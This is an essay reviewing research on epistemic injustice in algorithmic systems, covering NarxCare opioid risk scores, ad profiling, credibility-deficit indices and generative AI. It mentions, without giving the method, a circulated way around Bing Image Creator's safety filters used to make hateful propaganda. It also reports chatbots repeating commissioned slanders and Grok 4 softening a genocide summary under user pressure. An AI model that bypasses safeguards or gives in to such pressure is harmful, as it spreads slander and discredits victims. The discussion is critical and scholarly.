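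Another critic, Gillett, objected that Pozzi makes ordinary medicine sound free of epistemic injustice. Pozzi replied that she had not meant to imply this, and her original paper cites research showing that clinicians often underestimate women's pain. The remaining difference between a risk score and a clinician's judgment is that many institutions can consult the same score.

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) argue in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* that epistemic justice helps people keep control of medical systems. Hummel replies that medicine balances justice against other aims, such as benefit to the patient, and that a tool could in principle be worth using despite some injustice. Anyone defending the overdose score on these grounds would have to show that its benefit outweighs the harm, and the results from the second state make that difficult.

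### Who decides what addiction means

Pozzi also argues that NarxCare causes hermeneutical injustice. Doctors and patients already have the word "addiction", and medicine has criteria for it. But in her view, NarxCare's inputs, weights and thresholds give the word a different meaning in practice, which neither doctors nor patients can revise. She calls this "automated hermeneutical appropriation", in which a system establishes shared meanings without human oversight and people then struggle to understand or dispute the labels it produces. Fricker had allowed that an ill-fitting concept can harm people, as a missing one can. Her example was Edmund White's autobiographical novel *A Boy's Own Story*, whose narrator does not recognise himself in the 1950s idea of a homosexual.

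One convention in the manual supports Pozzi's argument. Patients who take only sedatives still receive a narcotic score, because the company wants to remind doctors of the danger of combining sedatives with narcotics. The manual's example is a woman who scores 30 for narcotics although her record contains none. A doctor who did not know this could easily misread the score.

But neither type of score is meant to measure addiction. Patients who take large amounts of medication as guidelines recommend get mid-range Narx Scores by design. Clinicians and pharmacists are the ones who infer "addict" from a high score. Surgeons have found another use for the overdose score. In *Preoperative NarxCare overdose risk scores greater than 100*, Khan, Emara and colleagues (2026) studied 5,424 hip-replacement patients and linked scores above 100 to less improvement and more dissatisfaction, although the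 manual puts everything below 200 in its lowest risk band. People interpret the numbers at every stage, so "automated" is an overstatement. Pozzi's complaint is more convincing if it is about who takes part, since the patients being labelled have no say in what the label means.

Kathryn herself had the concepts she needed. She knew she was not addicted, could say so in words any doctor would understand, and found the likely cause of the error. She needed someone to believe her and correct the record.

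### Seeing only one's own results

Kathryn knew that she had a score, but *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* (Milano and Prunkl, 2025) is about people who do not know how a system has classified them or what it shows other users. Profiling means automatically inferring things about a person from personal data, and websites use it to choose which posts, products and advertisements each visitor sees.

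Milano and Prunkl divide the life of a concept into three stages. People first form it, often by noticing a pattern in their experiences and naming it. The wider society then takes it up. Finally, individuals apply it to their own lives. All three stages depend on what they call epistemic infrastructure, the places and channels through which people can compare experiences. Carmita Wood's supporters had a university seminar in which women had already discussed unwanted advances. Personalisation weakens this infrastructure by isolating people who each see only their own results, an effect called epistemic fragmentation.

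Suppose a woman's social media page shows her advertisements only for low-paid jobs. A 2015 experiment found a similar pattern when researchers who set the gender to female on Google's advertising settings page received fewer advertisements for high-paying jobs. The woman cannot see a man's page, so she has no reason to think hers is unusual. She may know what sex discrimination is and still not realise that it is happening to her, which is a failure at the stage of application.

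Fragmentation can block the earlier stages too. Platforms sort people into machine-made groups that often match no familiar category such as sex or race. If one of these groups regularly received worse offers, its members would not know they belonged to it and could hardly invent a name for their treatment. Even if some users identified a pattern, they would have little influence over the platform's categories. Milano and Prunkl give the example of content moderation, where companies write fixed rules about harmful posts and treat users as people to protect, with no part in revising the rules.

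They acknowledge that isolation is not always bad. Anonymity lets people explore ideas without fear, and the internet has helped members of marginalised groups find one another. Isolation is also not always complete. Rodríguez overcame his when other prisoners let him see their assessments.

### Is it hermeneutical injustice if the words exist?

The absence of prejudice matters less here than in Kathryn's case, because hermeneutical injustice does not require a culprit. An advertising system can contribute to it even if nobody is prejudiced against women. But it does require a gap in shared concepts caused by the group's marginalisation.

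The woman who sees advertisements for low-paid jobs has the concept of discrimination but does not know what other people see. Milano and Prunkl count the inability to apply a concept as a separate kind of gap, and compare it to the experience of Aimee, a character in the television series *Sex Education*. After a man assaults her on a bus, Aimee knows the term for such acts but cannot connect it with what happened to her until friends help her talk about it. The comparison is imperfect because Aimee knows what the man did and has trouble understanding it, while the job-seeker would understand her situation at once if she saw the evidence. If missing evidence were enough for a hermeneutical injustice, a shopper who did not know that a store charged other customers less would also suffer one.

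Fragmentation also affects everyone, including men who see the better jobs. Milano and Prunkl answer that it does most damage to groups that already suffer discrimination, because it hides the discrimination from them. That is a good reason to call the result unjust, but Fricker's condition is about who helped to make the concepts, not who is harmed most. The job-seeker's case fits better under Coady's category of unfairly distributed information. Hermeneutical injustice is a more plausible description for the machine-made groups, whose members may lack both the evidence and a name for what they have in common.

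### What an explanation can repair

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems and significantly affect their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation using the system what part the system played in the decision and what the decision's main elements were. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes targeted job advertising.

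Such a right helps people who know about a decision and want to contest it. A rejected applicant could learn that a program had marked her down for lacking a qualification she has. The right would do less for the woman who was shown advertisements for low-paid jobs, because nobody tells her about the jobs she wasn't shown, so she has no decision to ask about. It might also have done little for Kathryn, even under European law, because she had already found the likely explanation herself and needed a correction.

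An explanation can even conceal the problem. Suppose an employer uses a program that rejects applicants with gaps in their employment, and truthfully tells each rejected woman that this was the reason. Only a comparison of all the applicants would show that the rule excludes far more women than men, and that people with gaps do the job just as well. Milano and Prunkl warn that a plausible individual explanation can work as a form of gaslighting by making the applicant believe that the fault is hers.

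In the best-known cases, researchers with access to many people's results made the comparison. Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that an American program for allocating extra health care underestimated the needs of Black patients because it used past spending as a measure of illness. The patients had not reported the problem, and most could not have known that a program was involved. Milano and Prunkl therefore recommend searchable archives of what platforms show to different audiences, access to data for researchers, and ways for users to compare what they see. These measures would also help people who never suspect they have a reason to ask questions.

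### Measuring a credibility deficit

*Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, by Camilla Quaresmini, Lisa Piccinin and Valentina Breschi (April 2026), defines an epistemic deficit as the gap between an ideal condition and the actual one. For testimony, the ideal is that the credibility a hearer assigns to a speaker, *c*, matches the speaker's reliability, *r*. When *c* is less than *r*, the deficit is *r* − *c*.

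Suppose four people, each with a reliability of 0.8, are split into two groups of two. In each group, hearers assign one member a credibility of 0.8 and the other 0.2.

| Person | Group | Reliability | Credibility | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 4 | B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Average credibility is 0.5 in both groups, so comparing group averages reveals no problem, even though two reliable people go largely unbelieved. The Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, does detect the disparity. It is the sum of the absolute differences between every ordered pair of people, divided by twice the mean times the square of the number of people. Here, eight ordered pairs differ by 0.6, so the sum is 4.8, and the divisor is 2 × 0.5 × 4² = 16. The index is therefore 0.3, where 0 would mean perfect equality.

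The Gini index can also miss a credibility deficit that everyone shares. If hearers gave all four people a credibility of only 0.2, the index would fall to 0, although each person would have a deficit of 0.6. An auditor would therefore need to look at the deficits as well as the index. Quaresmini and colleagues propose a family of indices for this reason. Some are sensitive to people at the bottom, some to concentration at the top, and one, the dissimilarity index, to whether two groups occupy different positions. In the example above, the dissimilarity index is 0 because both groups have the same spread.

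They tested the indices on a simulated social network of 100 people in two equal groups whose opinions started far apart. Over 50 rounds, each person's opinion moved towards a weighted average of their contacts' opinions while staying partly tied to its starting point. In one version, the platform did nothing. In another, it periodically increased the influence of everyone in one group by 50%, and in a third, it did the same for a random half of the network.

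Both kinds of boost made attention more unequal than it was without intervention. The random boost raised overall inequality more, but the targeted boost separated the groups far more. An auditor who looked only at overall inequality would have judged the targeted boost milder. The targeted boost also spread opinions further apart across the whole network while bringing the two groups' opinions closer together.

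The simulation shows that the indices can disagree in informative ways, but it does not measure testimonial injustice. The simulated people have no level of reliability, so there is no way to tell whether they receive too much or too little attention. The indices also treat an opinion of 0.9 as more of something than an opinion of 0.1, even though the direction of the scale is arbitrary and reversing it could change several of the results.

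Even a perfect measurement of the deficits would not show what caused them. Quaresmini and colleagues reserve the word "injustice" for deficits that are systematic and shaped by prejudice about identity, and a clerical error could produce the same numbers as those in the table. Comparing the chosen groups could also miss a prejudice. If persons 2 and 4 both had a history of addiction, grouping the same four people by that history would produce averages of 0.8 and 0.2. That pattern would justify an investigation, but it would not prove prejudice, because the hearers might have relied on a bad score without being prejudiced against people with addictions. In practice, someone would also have to establish how reliable each speaker is, and reports of pain often can't be checked independently. An experiment could avoid that difficulty by giving doctors identical accounts of pain, varying only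 the patient's identity or risk score, and recording whom they believe.

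## Generative AI: four proposed kinds of injustice and the case against stretching the term

Kay and colleagues think generative AI needs a separate account of epistemic injustice because it produces statements, explanations and pictures, whereas earlier work on algorithms dealt mostly with systems that sort people into categories. An opioid score, for example, is a three-digit number that can lead a doctor to disbelieve a patient, while a chatbot can describe the patient, or people like her, in fluent sentences. People can take what generative systems produce as testimony, and it then becomes part of the material from which everyone learns about one another.

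A generative model can memorise common prejudices from its training data and recombine them into new statements and images. Whether the result wrongs anyone depends partly on the audience. In Fricker's cases, a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility. Kay and colleagues worry that people also give the machine too much, and believe its account over that of the people it describes. Fricker did not normally count such credibility excess as an injustice, but here it harms the people whose own account is disbelieved.

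Kay and colleagues propose four kinds of generative epistemic injustice: amplified testimonial injustice, manipulative testimonial injustice, hermeneutical ignorance, and hermeneutical access injustice.

### Falsehoods on request

Amplified testimonial injustice happens when a model reproduces and spreads socially biased views from its training data. The main evidence comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In *Misinformation Monitor*, Brewster, Arvanitis and Sadeghi (2023) prompted ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, with 100 false narratives, and it advanced 80 of them. Two months later, in the March issue, Arvanitis, Sadeghi and Brewster (2023) repeated the test with GPT-4, which advanced all 100.

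When asked to write from the Chinese Communist Party's point of view, ChatGPT described the camps that hold Uyghurs as "vocational education and training centers". It also repeated the broadcaster Alex Jones's claim that families bereaved by the 2018 Parkland school shooting were "crisis actors".

The models produced falsehoods that the testers wanted, and no reader came to disbelieve a Uyghur or a Parkland parent as a result. A ghostwriter who drafts propaganda for a client may do wrong, but has not misjudged anybody's honesty. Kay and colleagues concede that the exercise was a simulation, but reply that it exposed slanders the models had memorised and would repeat to comply with a user's request. That is evidence of a risk, though not always of the risk they name. Prejudice against an ethnic minority could easily lead people to disbelieve Uyghur witnesses. But the Parkland families became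 targets because they campaigned for gun control, so the slander against them is closer to a political smear.

*A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (Mollema, 2025) gives a fictional example of a chatbot stating a falsehood that nobody requested. An immigrant called Immanuel asks a city's chatbot about housing in the centre, and it answers that immigrants shouldn't live there because of crime. The answer insults and misinforms him, but he only asked a question, so he made no claim that anyone could disbelieve.

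Newer chatbots still repeat falsehoods, though less often than the 2023 figures might suggest. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) put the rate for ten leading chatbots at 35 percent in August 2025, up from 18 percent a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) linked the rise to the chatbots declining fewer questions and being able to search the web, changes that had also made them more useful. By January 2026 the rate for eleven chatbots was just over 28 percent, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026).

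For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers asked six chatbots 30 questions in July about falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions were neutral and half assumed the falsehood was true. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time, and failed less often than the first page of search results did. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six corrected the premise. These percentages don't form a single trend, because the tests used different claims and methods, and asking a question is a different test from requesting propaganda.

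*Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (Kryshtal, 2026) came closer to the situation Kay and colleagues fear. The study tested nine model configurations in 90 short conversations each about armed conflicts. Overall failure rates ranged from 6 to 47 percent. When the user pressed for "balance" about documented atrocities, five of the nine failed at least 80 percent of the time. When one user wanted a summary of the Srebrenica genocide to sound more neutral, Grok 4 removed the word "genocide" from the title and presented the legal finding as one perspective among others, although international courts have confirmed it.

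This user asked for fairness, and the result gave the survivors' account and its denial equal standing. This case seems much closer to an undeserved credibility deficit than a commissioned hoax does. The failure is avoidable, since Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning failed only 7 percent of the conversations that pressed for balance. These results call for some caution because Claude Sonnet 4 also judged the conversations, although two peacebuilding practitioners independently scored a sample to calibrate the scale.

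Even so, Kryshtal measured what models write, not what readers believe. Researchers could give participants a survivor's testimony, also show half of them a chatbot's "balanced" summary, and compare how much each group believed the survivor. They could use the deficit measure *r* − *c* to record any undeserved loss of belief, but it would not show whether prejudice caused that loss.

### Forgeries, and crying forgery

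Manipulative testimonial injustice is deliberate. After Microsoft released Bing Image Creator, a guide to getting round its safety filters circulated on the message board 4chan. Researchers at the investigative group Bellingcat used the same method to generate antisemitic, Islamophobic and racist propaganda. Kay and colleagues also include dismissing a genuine recording as a fake. For example, a candidate for Congress in Missouri claimed that the video of George Floyd's murder by police was a deepfake, meaning a realistic AI forgery. Liars can exploit the public's general doubt about recordings, an advantage known as the "liar's dividend".

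By Fricker's definition, the forger is a deceiver like Tom Ripley, not a prejudiced hearer. Kay and colleagues knowingly widen the term, arguing that deliberate falsehoods often exploit and reinforce prejudice. But Ripley's remarks also exploited and reinforced prejudice, and Fricker still wanted a separate name for what he did.

People who believe a forgery because they are prejudiced against its targets, and who then disbelieve those targets, do them a testimonial injustice. The forgery helps bring this injustice about, and it can be very bad without being an instance of testimonial injustice itself. Kay and colleagues come close to this position when they write that hateful images leave the groups they depict "vulnerable to testimonial injustice".

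The claim about the Floyd video is harder to classify. If the candidate sincerely believed it because of prejudice, the candidate was the kind of hearer Fricker had in mind. If not, the candidate was more like Ripley. In either case, nobody had to generate a fake video. Once people know that convincing forgeries exist, someone who already distrusts Black witnesses has a respectable-sounding reason to reject even filmed evidence. This excuse seems to be new, and it comes more from generative AI's reputation than from its output.

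### Misread cultures

In March 2023 a blogger discussed pictures from the image generator Midjourney that imagined a time traveller's group selfies. The pictures showed groups of Native Americans, of Japanese feudal warriors, and of Spanish conquistadors with Aztec warriors, all smiling broadly for the camera. The blogger thought they imposed an American habit of smiling on peoples with other customs of facial expression. Kay and colleagues call this generative hermeneutical ignorance, meaning that a system misrepresents or omits a group because it lacks cultural understanding.

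A bad picture does not necessarily leave a gap in anyone's concepts. The blogger could say exactly what was wrong with the smiles, and historians still have the concept of conquest. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that the pictures show past periods, but argue that people need an honest and varied record of history to build shared concepts. On that view, the pictures contribute at most slightly to some future gap.

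The idea of *willful* hermeneutical ignorance, which they take from the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus, gives them a stronger case. It applies when a group has put its experience into words, and may understand it well, but more powerful people go on misunderstanding it. Qadri and colleagues, for instance, consulted South Asian users about how image generators erased or misrepresented their cultures. If a company received such findings and changed nothing, it would be fair to charge the company, though not its image generator, with willful ignorance.

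Kay and colleagues also argue that the problem comes from the limits of current technology, because models have no bodies and no lived experience of a culture. One part of Kryshtal's study, which used conversations containing ethnic slurs such as "inyenzi" for Tutsi and "kalar" for Rohingya, counts against a strong version of this claim. The best models passed all of these conversations, while Grok 4 failed 60 percent of them. All the models lack lived experience, so that lack cannot explain the difference between them. Kryshtal attributes the difference mainly to what each model learned in training.

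Grok 4 failed more seriously when a user preparing a medical needs assessment in Myanmar complained that "kalar communities" were now "claiming" to be Rohingya. It did not object to the slur "kalar", and it called the identity "a point of contention". An aid organisation that relied on this answer might doubt people's accounts of their own identity, which would be a testimonial injustice if the doubt came from the prejudice in the slur.

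### One question, two languages

Access injustice occurs when a generative system gives people unequal access to information because of their identity. Kay and colleagues illustrate it with an early version of Steinert and Kazenwadel's *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT* (2024). The researchers repeatedly asked GPT-3.5 how many people particular airstrikes had killed, using Hebrew and Arabic for Israeli strikes and Turkish and Kurdish for Turkish strikes. The estimates were 34 percent lower, give or take 11 points, in the attacker's language. Answers in that language were also more likely to include a denial that the strike had happened. A simpler analysis of GPT-4 found the same trend.

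Kay and colleagues compare these answers to an attacker's attempts to play down deaths and so discredit its critics. In the published study, Steinert and Kazenwadel suggest a less direct explanation. They think GPT-3.5 confused one attack with another and gave figures from the deadliest and best-known attacks, which people had written about more in the victims' language. The death tolls in both languages were higher than those in Arabic news reports from the days after each strike, so the lower estimate may have been nearer to those reports. It is still troubling that two communities at war received different accounts of the same deaths, and that most users would find this hard to detect, as the University of Zurich points out.

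This looks like the unfair distribution of information, and even then it is hard to say who received the smaller share. Hebrew speakers got lower death figures than Arabic speakers did, but the deaths understated by comparison were Palestinian. Kay and colleagues reply that withholding information because of someone's identity damages that person's capacity to receive knowledge. That is true, but it is equally true in Coady's example of a child kept out of school.

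*Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice* (Miragoli, 2024) describes a more specific wrong, "zetetic injustice", which means unjustly obstructing someone's attempt to find something out. In Miragoli's example, a girl called Irina has feelings for other girls and searches Google to understand them. She finds mostly heterosexual perspectives and sexualised content, and comes away with a view of her sexuality that doesn't feel like her own. Miragoli blames "epistemic conformism", the tendency of machine learning to treat information as relevant only if it is statistically common. Irina's case comes close to meeting Fricker's conditions. Unlike someone who asks about an airstrike and just needs a reliable number, she cannot make sense of an important experience, and people like her have had an unequal part in producing the material that dominates her results.

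Differences between languages have persisted since GPT-3.5. In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) audited ten chatbots in seven languages and found failure rates above 50 percent in Russian and Chinese, counting refusals to answer as failures. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues identified one likely cause. They found 3.1 million Chinese documents in a public collection of training data that matched state-coordinated media. When they trained Llama 2, an open model, on as few as 6,400 more documents of this kind, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model nearly 80 percent of the time when questioned in Chinese.

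Commercial models showed the pattern this experiment predicts. Annotators judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China than the English one in 75.3 percent of comparisons. Across 37 countries, answers in the national language favoured the government more where the press was less free, although this finding is only a correlation. A government that controls the press denies its citizens an equal part in making the public record, so Fricker's condition of marginalisation plausibly holds. But a flattering answer about a president mainly deprives citizens of information and criticism, without leaving anyone short of a concept.

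Other languages barely appear online at all. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, note that Javanese, with more than 69 million speakers, has a smaller digital presence than Icelandic, with about 320,000. They classify 27 percent of the world's languages as above the median in everyday strength but below it online. Speakers of these languages have a serious complaint about distribution. Khanna and Li also argue that a model which processes Swahili less well than English in effect treats the Swahili speaker's testimony as less reliable. This stretches the term too far, because a listener can misunderstand a speaker, as a tourist might misunderstand directions in Swahili, without doubting the speaker's word.

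### Wearing away other ways of understanding

Mollema predicts a loss of concepts as well as information. Models learn mainly from Western material, much of it in English, and present what they have learned as if it came from no particular place. Their answers therefore default to the most common concepts. As people elsewhere come to depend on these answers to learn and explain things, their own rarer concepts fall out of use. Mollema calls the result "generative hermeneutical erasure".

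The main example is the thought of the Akan people of Ghana, in which *okra* gives life to the body and *ntoro* is a spiritual inheritance from the father. In July 2025 Mollema asked ChatGPT questions such as "What gives life to the body?" and reports that no answer mentioned these ideas. ChatGPT can define the words if asked, but the complaint is that it does not use them unprompted.

Research by Atari and colleagues, which Mollema cites, supports the claim about a Western default. People who sort the words "bread", "lettuce" and "oven" by category pair bread with lettuce, while those who sort by function pair bread with oven. ChatGPT leaned strongly towards sorting by category, as people in Western, industrialised countries do. But the default is not the same everywhere, since *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* found that answers vary with the region a model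 comes from and the language of the question.

Mollema also cites the Chinese model DeepSeek, which refused to tell reporters who the dissident artist Ai Weiwei is. This is a different problem from biased training data, because adding more material about Ai Weiwei would not lift an official ban. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes government restrictions on companies from biases that models inherit from their data.

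Mollema accepts that cultures share too much for any model to erase a whole way of thinking, and limits the claim of erasure to what is rare and distinctive, which is also what a statistical system is most likely to leave out. A harder problem is that the evidence so far is about models, while erasure would happen to people. ChatGPT's omission of the Akan concept of *okra* does not show that any Akan speaker has stopped using it.

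Researchers could test for this loss by giving some Ghanaian students an ordinary chatbot tutor, others a tutor that uses Akan concepts where they fit, and a third group no chatbot. Months later, they would ask all the students to explain, in their own language, a person's character or a family resemblance. If the first group used Akan concepts less than the others, that would support the prediction. Without such a comparison, it would be hard to separate the effect of chatbots from that of churches and English-language schooling, which have competed with these concepts for much longer. A decline would also not be unjust in itself, since people sometimes give up an idea because they prefer another. It would be unjust if people had too little say in the system that replaced these concepts.

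### Remedies and automatic credibility

Kay and colleagues would first involve affected groups in developing these systems. They admit that such participation is not yet common in the industry, and that it may be impossible where developers are willfully ignorant. They also want better data about under-represented groups, gathered with the groups' consent and kept under their control, perhaps through public trusts. Mollema also proposes building models for particular countries and languages, and protecting libraries and other sources that do not depend on AI. These measures would make sense even if most of the problem turned out to be distributive.

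Tracing the origin of content would help most against forgery. A watermark, a hidden or visible sign that AI made something, could expose a fabricated image, but it doesn't show whether the content is true. Readers may doubt an accurate statement because it is marked as AI-generated, and a lie that a person typed has no watermark.

AI could also help find injustices. Kay and colleagues suggest first asking members of a group which popular stories discredit them. Researchers would then turn these stories into prompts to see whether models repeat them, or search training data for similar passages and identify the websites where those passages are most common. Members of the group would judge the results. This improves on a general test for false claims because the people concerned help decide what counts as a slander, but it would not show whether readers believed it.

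*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) goes further and makes resistance to epistemic injustice a condition for relying on generative AI in high-stakes work. Developers might be tempted to meet that condition by building a program that decides whom to believe. Kay and colleagues warn that any algorithm that automatically assigns credibility risks committing testimonial injustice itself, and that automated fact-checkers can also discredit marginalised people. Of the systems discussed in this field, a program that rates speakers comes closest to being the hearer that Fricker's definition requires.

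Chatbots already make such judgements, often usefully. In NPR's test, ChatGPT cautioned that figures for a petition against Taiwan's president seemed to come from Chinese state media. But a chatbot that ranked official statements above residents' complaints would have failed the people of Flint, Michigan, whose case opens the discussion by Kay and colleagues. After the city began drawing its water from the polluted Flint River, residents reported that their tap water was discoloured and smelled of sewage, and the authorities repeatedly dismissed them. Academic researchers later found alarming levels of lead.
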